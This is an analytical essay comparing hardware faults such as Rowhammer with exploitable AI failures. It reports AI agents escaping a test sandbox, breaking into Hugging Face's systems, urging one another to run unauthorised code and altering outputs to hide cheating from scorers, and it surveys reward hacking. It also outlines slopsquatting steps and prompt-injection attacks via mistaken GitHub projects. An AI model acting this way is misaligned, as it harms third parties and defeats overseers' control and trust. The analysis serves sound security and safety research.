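Microsoft publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws and has changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study. Its definition of one type of attack, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, requires an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Google's earlier rules contained the same phrase. Language models often pick each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A flaw that appears in one run in 100 doesn't fit this definition, even if an attacker can run the model 100 times.

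### A hijack that works half the time

For attacks on agents, OpenAI says the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". Many successful hardware attacks, including those on the Xbox 360 and Xbox One, worked far less often.

A low success rate matters less if many agents read the same text. A hidden instruction that only 1% of agents obey falls far short of the threshold, but on a web page that thousands of agents visit, it does more harm than an instruction that always works on a page that ten agents visit.

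It also isn't clear what counts as one attempt. If an instruction works 10% of the time and an agent encounters it on seven pages, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, assuming the attempts are independent. Counting each page as an attempt gives a success rate of 10%, but counting all seven as one attempt gives 52%, which just qualifies.

The threshold does make reports much easier to check. If a hijack works half the time, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 1% of the time, a reviewer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Even then, a single success might be an error the agent sometimes makes without the attacker's text. To rule that out, the reviewer would also have to run the agent many times without the text.

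OpenAI's detailed rules may be more lenient than its announcement. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the 50% requirement far too high, but it also quotes OpenAI as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher shows that the result is not "a one-off fluke". Requiring that evidence is reasonable for rare faults because it makes the reporter do the 300 runs. But a researcher who has read only the announcement may not report a hijack that works 1% of the time. The post complains that OpenAI doesn't disclose which reports it has accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell how it applies the exception.

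### The case for narrow scopes

Bug bounties work best for separate flaws that a company can fix and then test. A programmer can repair a faulty permission check by changing a few lines of code, but training a model to refuse one jailbreak may not stop a reworded version. OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Paying for every reworded jailbreak would cost a lot without necessarily making the model safer.

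A different reporting channel may also work better for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that Google's feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. But researchers have little incentive to use such channels. Piao and colleagues found eight companies that directed AI reports to a separate form or address, and none paid for the reports.

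Companies can check only a limited number of reports, and almost anyone can get a chatbot to state something false. Bounty programs for ordinary software are already struggling with reports written with AI. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in 2026 because it received too many, and that Google began asking for short reports with concrete proof of a bug. After a similar surge, Google phased out some bonuses for Chrome flaws, as SecurityWeek reported. If Google also paid for hallucinations, its reviewers might have no time for other reports.

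Companies can limit the workload by holding invitation-only events. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company's first event for AI flaws, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. By October, Google had paid over $430,000 in total for AI flaws. That total appears to include the event, which would mean researchers had earned very little from AI reports outside it.

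Piao and colleagues compare AI models with spell-checkers. Nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in a false or abusive text. They found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. They recommend that companies track these problems through reporting channels separate from bug bounties and give outside researchers access to the data.

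This defence is strong for ordinary hallucinations and for jailbreaks that produce rude or easily available text. It is weaker for a rare hijack of someone else's agent, which crosses a security boundary and may have a specific cause. Being hard to fix also doesn't make a flaw less of a security problem. Nobody can patch the memory cells in a chip that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, but its owner still needs to know about the attack to decide who may share the machine.

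### Slow responses

Some AI companies were slow to respond to a security report before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Text can contain characters that take up no space on the screen, so a computer can receive a different input from the one a reader sees. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible change could disrupt their language-processing systems. They received little response, and most of the providers did not introduce fixes at the time, according to Piao and colleagues. The usual reasons for excluding AI flaws don't explain this well, because an attacker can insert the same characters every time and a company can filter many of them out before the text reaches the model.

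Piao and colleagues found that disclosure policies generally lagged behind both research and real incidents. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company listed such attacks as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Tripadvisor made the earliest policy change concerning AI when it excluded its AI product in December 2018, at least six years after the first public reports of AI incidents.

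The delay was shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, though the evidence on prompt injection is doubtful. The study lists Asana as accepting it in 2020, but gives the month as March in one place and June in another. Both dates are more than two years before prompt injection became widely known, so the date may be wrong.

A late change in policy also doesn't prove that a company ignored the flaw until then. Piao and colleagues point out that the company may have accepted reports under its general rules or worked on the problem internally, as Intel did with Rowhammer before 2015.

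## Have AI quirks already been turned into attacks?

Hallucinated names have come closer than any other AI quirk to being a criminal tool, yet most companies that mention hallucinations in their bounty rules exclude them. Researchers have built working attacks that exploit these names. Criminals have also used names that AI models invent, but nobody has shown that the criminals got them from a model.

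Rowhammer became a security problem because a program could trigger it repeatedly and it changed other people's data. An AI quirk can be judged in the same way. To be a security problem, it must be repeatable, so that an attacker can plan on it. The attacker must also be able to trigger it or predict which ordinary requests will. Finally, it must harm someone other than the person who triggers it.

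### How an invented package name becomes an attack

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are code that others have published. Python programmers get most of their packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from one called npm. A short command installs a package by name, and the package can then run its own code on the computer. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name.

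AI models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Attackers can exploit this by "slopsquatting", which means registering the invented name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions and looks for package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names.
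3. Later, a programmer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model's answer includes the invented name.
5. The programmer's computer looks up the name, finds the attacker's package and installs it.
6. The malicious code runs on the programmer's computer, where it can look for passwords and access keys.

Without the second step, the installation would fail with an error message and the programmer would lose a few minutes, which is a minor reliability problem. As with bitsquatting, the attacker makes the mistake dangerous by registering the wrong name before anyone uses it.

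The attack is cheap. Publishing a package is free, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in fees. Checking that a suggested package exists doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker has already published it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that the attacker can also write convincing documentation for it.

### Why recurrence matters more than the error rate

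The standard measurements come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models questions from a programmers' forum and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 resulting code samples led to 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist, with 205,474 different invented names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%.

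These rates show how often programmers will be inconvenienced, but they are a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a million programmers a day ask a model for code. If the model invents a package in 20% of its answers but never uses the same name twice, an attacker who registers one of those names catches nobody. If it invents a package in only 0.1% of its answers but always uses the same name, the attacker can reach 1,000 programmers a day.

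To test whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, never for 39%, and between one and nine times for the other 18%. An attacker can therefore repeat a question a few times and register a name that keeps coming back. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern in memory chips, where most of the cells that flipped did so in every test.

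The repeat test covered only four models and only Python code, and each repetition used the same prompt. Programmers word their questions differently from one another, so a name probably recurs less often in practice.

Making a model's answers less random reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, since an invented name may be the model's most likely answer. A rule against names that closely resemble existing ones would also miss most of the invented names, because most aren't misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and almost half differed by six or more.

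Further training on answers without invented packages worked better. It cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss few developers would accept.

### Newer models share some of their inventions

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The share of packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was not much worse than the commercial ones, unlike earlier open models.

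This is roughly the level of the commercial models in 2024. The comparison is inexact because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models which packages their code needed, while Churilov took the names from the code and installation commands. Counting is difficult even within one study. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as errors, and the November corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

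All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

An outsider could not register all 104 names. Four belong to a part of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI blocks some others. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier, longer list and found 53 names that an outsider could register.

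*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models tended to make one-off errors rather than invent the same name. This is compatible with Churilov's result if most invented names are rare and a few are very common. But Churilov asked each model each question only once, so it's unclear whether 43% of the names would still recur every time.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov's list of shared names was online by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. During that time, one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others were registered, or about 1% of each group.

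Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the test was small and could reliably have detected only a large one, such as a rise from 1% to 10.5%. It is also unclear how many people saw the list. The archived copy had only 20 downloads.

At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep them from attackers.

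The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed before the study. This shows that attackers and models arrive at the same names, but not that the attackers got them from models. Both may have combined familiar words in the usual way. A model may also have picked up a name from text about the malicious package.

One npm package shows how hard it is to tell whether an attacker has exploited an AI quirk. When a programmer wants eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a model may suggest unused-imports, which was a malicious package. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that it still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas considers it a possible case of slopsquatting but concedes that the attacker's intention can't be proved. Some of the downloads may also have come from old instructions or from other software that depended on the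 package.

A larger campaign in August 2026 is weaker evidence. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. According to the headline, the packages exploited AI hallucinations, but a name can sound like something a model might invent without any model having suggested it.

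Package names invented by AI models pass all three tests. Ordinary programming questions trigger them, many are repeatable, and the harm falls on the programmer who installs the package. There is no confirmed criminal case in which the attacker took the name from a model and a victim installed the package on a model's advice.

### One mistake copied 237 times

An invented package name can spread without a model repeating it if people copy it. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files for AI agents, to a public code repository. At least two of them included instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, which didn't exist. The name appears to blend two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

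By January 2026, the instruction had spread to 237 repositories, mostly because people had copied the original repository in full. On 14 January, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the name before an attacker could. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that after the initial burst of automated downloads that any new package receives, the package still received one to four downloads a day.

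Eriksen attributes these to AI agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who is downloading, and Aikido sells protection against malicious packages. The package was a placeholder and harmed nobody. The case still shows that an attack doesn't require an AI to repeat an error often. A single error can affect many agents if they all read the file that contains it, just as one flipped bit in a stored web page can misdirect every visitor.

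An earlier experiment reached many more people. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist, and published an empty package under that name. Durnas reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its projects.

### Agents that fetch the wrong project

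Agents can make the attack quicker, because they may download something and follow its instructions without asking anyone. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project's GitHub address includes both its owner's name and its own. Users often ask for a project by its own name, such as "librepods", and leave the agent to work out the owner. If the agent guesses wrong, an attacker who has registered that address can supply a different project containing a prompt injection.

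The attacker can choose a currently popular project, knowing that many users will soon ask for it. In eight tests on coding assistants, with 20 attempts in each, the agent fetched the attacker's project and carried out the hidden instructions in 20–65% of attempts. In ten similar tests with invented skills for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, the success rate was 40–100%.

In seven of the eight tests on coding assistants, the rate was below OpenAI's 50% threshold for bounty reports. These were the researchers' own tests, not attacks on the public, but they show that an attacker can use an invented name to take control of a computer.

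### Invented web domains

Models also invent web addresses. *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) measured this for 913 well-known brands. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against malicious domains. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts to two small commercial models and collected 2.1 million web addresses, of which 37% led nowhere. From these it derived about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered.

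That total is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown. Only about 87,600 of the dead addresses had an unregistered main domain, so there could be no more than about that many unregistered domains. The rest had an invented page or subdomain on a domain someone already owned, which an attacker can't register. The prompts were also designed to provoke invented addresses, so ordinary users probably see fewer.

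Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses at a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace, even at the least random setting. Someone registered the domain 23 days later and used it for a phishing kit, a set of ready-made pages for stealing customers' payment details.

Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain name the same way Unit 42's own system did, through a model's predictions, but there is little evidence for this. According to logs, the attacker used an AI coding assistant to copy the real marketplace and write the kit, but Unit 42 does not report that the assistant suggested the domain. It also does not report any victims who reached the domain through a model's output.

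Another of its cases suggests that attackers don't need a model to find such names. Unit 42's system produced a domain that combined the name of a bank in the United Arab Emirates with the word "business", but someone had registered it 11 months earlier. Phishers have long added words like "login" or "business" to the names of banks. If a company watches many thousands of such domains, criminals will register some of them without a model's help.

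A better test would compare the domains that models invented with equally plausible domains they did not invent. If phishers registered both kinds equally often, the models would be good at predicting phishing domains but would not be causing the attacks. Unit 42 reports no such comparison. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* classes the finding as an incident in which harm occurred, but the entry is AI-generated and relies on Unit 42's research.

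The invented domains are repeatable, and the phishing sites were plainly meant to harm others. The case may not pass the second test, because it isn't clear that ordinary questions lead many people to these domains.

### Two older quirks

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described "glitch tokens" that made OpenAI's models behave erratically. For example, when a user asked a model to repeat the token SolidGoldMagikarp, it might reply with "distribute". Other tokens led to evasive or insulting replies.

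SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user. The name probably appeared often in the text OpenAI used to compile the token list but rarely in the text it used to train the models, so the models had learned almost nothing about it. OpenAI soon changed how ChatGPT responded to the known examples, and its later models use different token lists. Researchers have since found poorly trained tokens in many other models.

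Glitch tokens have fairly repeatable effects, and anyone can trigger them by typing the token. But the reported effects were mostly strange answers in the user's own session. Someone could hide such a token in a document to spoil another person's AI summary, though this would be more like vandalism than theft.

The other quirk also looked harmless at first. When told to repeat a word forever, ChatGPT would eventually stop and produce unrelated text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that some of this text was copied word for word from the model's training data, which can include private information. They compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages after spending about $200.

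Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. In early August, several other people independently noticed the same odd behaviour but didn't realise that the model was reproducing its training data. The researchers admit that they missed this at first too. It took a search through a huge collection of documents to show that the strange text was a leak.

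This quirk passes all three tests, since any user could trigger it repeatedly and the people whose data leaked had no part in the conversation. But it was less general than invented package names, because the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and on no other commercial model tested.

Blocking requests for endless repetition may not be enough. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the behaviour to an early part of the network that processes a repeated token as if it were the first token of a text. It also describes an attack that causes the same error without repeating anything, so a simple filter for repetition would miss it. The paper did not measure how often that attack releases training data, and it remains unclear why the error leads to a leak at all.

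## Where does the comparison between hardware faults and AI failures break down?

The case for expecting AI failures to go the way of hardware faults has four premises:

1. Developers dismiss some AI failures as noise, hallucination or quirks.
2. Some of these failures are repeatable, and an outsider can trigger them.
3. Triggering them can cross a security boundary.
4. The people who sort reports are poorly placed to notice.

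The argument works only if the first three premises are true of the same failure. All three are true of invented package names, so it holds for at least one kind of failure. How far it extends to other kinds depends on the objections to each premise and on some differences between chips and models.

### Do developers really dismiss these failures?

A company that excludes hallucinations from its bug bounty may still be working hard to reduce them. Making models more accurate is a large part of an AI developer's job, so it may be wrong to say that the company dismisses hallucinations.

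But this work mostly aims to lower the error rate, which is what customers notice. Intel also measured success by the failure rate when it worked on Rowhammer before 2015. A lower rate of invented package names helps programmers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has registered a name that models keep generating. It is fairer to say that developers treat some failures as a matter of quality, which is enough for the argument.

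### Do the failures last long enough to exploit?

An attacker may prepare for an error that no longer occurs, because models choose words partly at random and companies replace their models every few months. Randomness may be the smaller obstacle, since many invented package names come back when someone repeats the prompt. But many names may disappear when a company replaces its model. As Churilov notes, 81% of the different names in the 2024 study of 16 models each came from only one model.

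An attacker can use the package names that more than one model invents. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini come from different companies, yet both invented 344 of the 1,005 names they produced in total. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and that several models learn the same wrong name from them. If so, retraining one company's model won't remove the error from the others. Churilov tested each model only once, in April 2026, so the overlap shows that different models share errors, but not how long those errors last.

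### Is the flaw in the model or in the software around it?

A model only produces text, so if another program installs whatever package the text names, the flaw is arguably in that program. Piao and colleagues describe a related view, that how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, so AI failures don't need a separate category.

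This is a good rule, and it supports the premise more than it undermines it, but it is hard to apply when nobody breaks an access rule. Anyone may register an unused package name, and programmers may install what they like. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that covers this case. A vulnerability is a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and it may arise from unexpected interactions between systems. A company has an implicit policy that strangers must not run code on its programmers' computers, even if it has never written this down.

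The objection does point to the best place for a defence, which is the system around the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For example, an agent that can install only approved packages is safe from invented package names, however many the model produces. Whether an AI failure crosses a boundary therefore depends on the surrounding system as well as the model.

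### Would reviewers notice?

Since 2006, researchers have been asking whether machine learning can be secure. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning published in two years. By then Microsoft, where some of them worked, had given its machine-learning engineers a threat model to use before release and its incident responders a standard way to classify flaws. The engineers who first investigated Rowhammer had nothing comparable. Of the differences between the two cases, this one most weakens the argument that AI failures could follow Rowhammer's path from reliability fault to security exploit.

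But what researchers know doesn't always reach the people who run the systems. In 2020, Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the two groups. A recent case suggests that similar gaps remain, even inside one company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team closed the holes it knew about. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed.

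### How models differ from chips

A memory chip's specification requires that reading one address not change the data at another, so a single bit flipped this way proves a fault. But for most prompts, no document states what an AI model should answer. Its developer chooses the training data and a scoring method, then tests the trained model to find out what it does.

The comparison is weaker because it is often unclear whether an AI failure is a fault at all. A company can also dismiss the failure more easily, since it can call almost any output expected behaviour. The rules of the CVE list, as Spring and colleagues quoted them in 2020, give the product's owner a strong say. An issue "MUST" count as a vulnerability if the owner considers it one, but only "MAY" count as one if an outsider reports a harmful effect.

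Hardware faults are rare, but models often make mistakes. The five models in Churilov's study named a nonexistent software package in 2.2–3.4% of their answers. AI failures are less dangerous in one respect, because people who expect mistakes can guard against them, whereas most programmers assume that memory works. But frequent errors also make an attack harder to notice. If a model gave a million answers a day and 3% of them contained an error, the daily total of 30,000 would typically vary by about 170 in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice an attack that added 100. The same 100 errors in a day would stand out on a server whose memory normally logs none.

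Weak memory cells differ from chip to chip, so a Rowhammer attacker has to search each target for them. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an attacker can use a private account to look for a useful error and expect it to affect other people too. This makes AI failures more dangerous than Rowhammer and more like software bugs.

Security teams have little practice with flaws that many products share. Spring and colleagues separate flaws in one product from flaws in an algorithm, which every product using the algorithm inherits. The last important algorithm flaw they could name in ordinary computing was from 2008, in MD5, a method of computing hashes. Nobody can patch the memory cells in chips already sold, but a company that runs its own model can change it for all users at once. If people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't change their copies.

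Engineers can often design out a hardware fault, but retraining a model tends to shift its errors rather than remove them. Models in the 2024 study invented JavaScript packages more often than Python ones. All five newer models in Churilov's study invented Python packages more often, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, yet the best model's error rate was almost the same as in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only about 18% of their invented names. This evidence is indirect because it compares different models, not one model before and after retraining.

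If errors change from one model version to the next, an attacker's list of useful errors and a defender's list of names to block both go out of date. A test passed by one version is also weak evidence about the next. However, the contrast with hardware is smaller than it looks, because Rowhammer has persisted despite several attempts to design it out.

### Intentional and unintentional failures

For a long time, safety standards covered accidents and left attackers to other documents. Siva Kumar and colleagues made a similar division when they compiled a single list of machine learning failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. They classed failures caused by an active adversary as intentional, and those where the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without an adversary as unintentional.

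The list has 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones. For each intentional failure, it shows which security property is at stake (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and whether the attacker breaks an access rule. In seven of the 11, the attacker does not. For all six unintentional failures, it gives the same entry for what is compromised, "Safety of the system".

Much the same weakness can appear in both halves of the list. If an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that the system classifies a normal scan as abnormal, that falls under perturbation attacks, as a violation of integrity. If noise gets into an image by accident, that falls under common corruptions, as a safety problem. Carefully chosen noise can do more damage than random noise, just as chosen bit flips can do more damage than random ones, but both kinds of noise cause errors because the model is sensitive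 to small changes. The entry for common corruption doesn't prompt an engineer to ask whether someone could cause it on purpose.

Invented package names don't fit well into either the intentional or the unintentional category. The failure starts as unintentional, because the model invents the name without an adversary. The harm then comes from an attacker who never touches the model, its training data or the programmer's question, and none of the 11 intentional failures describes that. A 2019 list can't fairly be expected to include slopsquatting, but the example shows a weakness in sorting flaws by intention, because a flaw can change category as soon as an attacker finds a use for it.

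The list was still an advance, because it put accidents and attacks side by side. Some later catalogues separated them again. In 2020 Microsoft worked with MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, and 11 others on a catalogue of security failures alone, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. They exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy". This limit is sensible, since a list of every possible inaccuracy would never end, but it means that an inaccuracy enters the list only after someone has worked out how to attack with it. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy for agents again covers safety and security together.

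### Does there have to be an attacker?

In the hardware attacks, a person chose which fault to exploit. In AI, training can also lead a model to exploit a flaw. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is a flawed measure of what the developer wants, training also favours behaviour that exploits the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), treated it as an accident caused by the wrong objective. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed it first among the unintentional failures they described.

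A low initial probability of failure gives little protection against training, just as it gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose a training task can't be solved as intended, but the model can reach a copy of the answer. At first the model looks for the copy in only one attempt in 10,000, so a tester who watches 100 attempts will almost certainly see nothing wrong. But honest attempts can't succeed, so training rewards only cheating. If each round of training doubles the odds of cheating, most attempts will be cheats after 14 rounds. Starting from one in a million would delay this by only six rounds.

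OpenAI's July incident seems to have started in a similar way, though real training is messier. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems to find them. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

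OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* examines how training may have contributed to this behaviour. One training task required an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI concedes that, at this scale, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. This evidence makes selection by training a likely cause, but OpenAI says only that it may have contributed.

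Models other than OpenAI's internal ones have this habit too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official repair, and some went on to search the rest of the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This explanation is plausible, but observing models after training can't prove how they acquired the habit.

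A malicious attacker picks a fault for the harm or profit it brings, whereas training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, and any harm is a side effect. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a victim, for example. The day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Fortune (2026) quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw no sign that the models had been scheming or trying to mislead their users.

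OpenAI's later report complicates that judgement a little. It found that some models tried to erase or alter their own outputs to hide cheating from the automated scorer, but it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the result. The extra work was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass. If training caused this behaviour, it produced a general habit of trying to satisfy scorers, even when doing so gained nothing.

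The difference from malice matters for defence because a developer can repair a scorer, remove impossible tasks or reward a model for giving up, none of which would deter a human attacker. The agents in the July incident also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more, though this does not guarantee that they would never attack.

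### Agents and models that write exploits

A person usually reads a chatbot's mistake before anything happens, but an agent with permission to install software or send messages can act on its mistake at once. This ability weakens the objection that a model only produces text, and it makes prompt injection more serious. Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to generative models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

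Agents can also mislead one another. In the July incident, one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted a go-ahead on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents, which could leave them open to manipulation. An outsider with access to such a message board might be able to direct the agents without a technical exploit.

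Using a second AI model as a monitor may help less than it seems. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the monitor's failures may be correlated with those of the model it checks. Both may then fail together, as control channels can when they share a power supply.

Models that write exploits shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it. Almost three years passed between Intel's first patent application on Rowhammer and the first published exploits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took about two days to get from publicly exposed login credentials to administrator-level access on several groups of Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws. The two cases are not fully comparable, because flaws in ordinary software are generally easier to exploit than weak memory cells. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

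For failures that companies now dismiss, the main effect of capable AI models may be to make the exploitable ones easier to find. Few people who knew about Rowhammer in 2012 also knew how to write exploits. A capable model could work through hundreds of processor errata or thousands of odd chatbot outputs and pick out the few that an attacker could use. That would make it riskier for a company to wait for a demonstrated attack before taking a flaw seriously. This is a forecast, because the July agents exploited ordinary software, not hardware faults or hallucinations.

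Defenders can use the same abilities. After the incident, OpenAI had its own models search its critical systems for vulnerabilities, and it advises other organisations to keep testing their defences with AI agents. A company could also have a model try to exploit the faults described in reports it would otherwise reject as noise, which would help reviewers who lack the time or expertise to try it themselves. But the company would still have to repair what the model found, and it can't replace a chip or retrain a model as fast as an agent can write an exploit.
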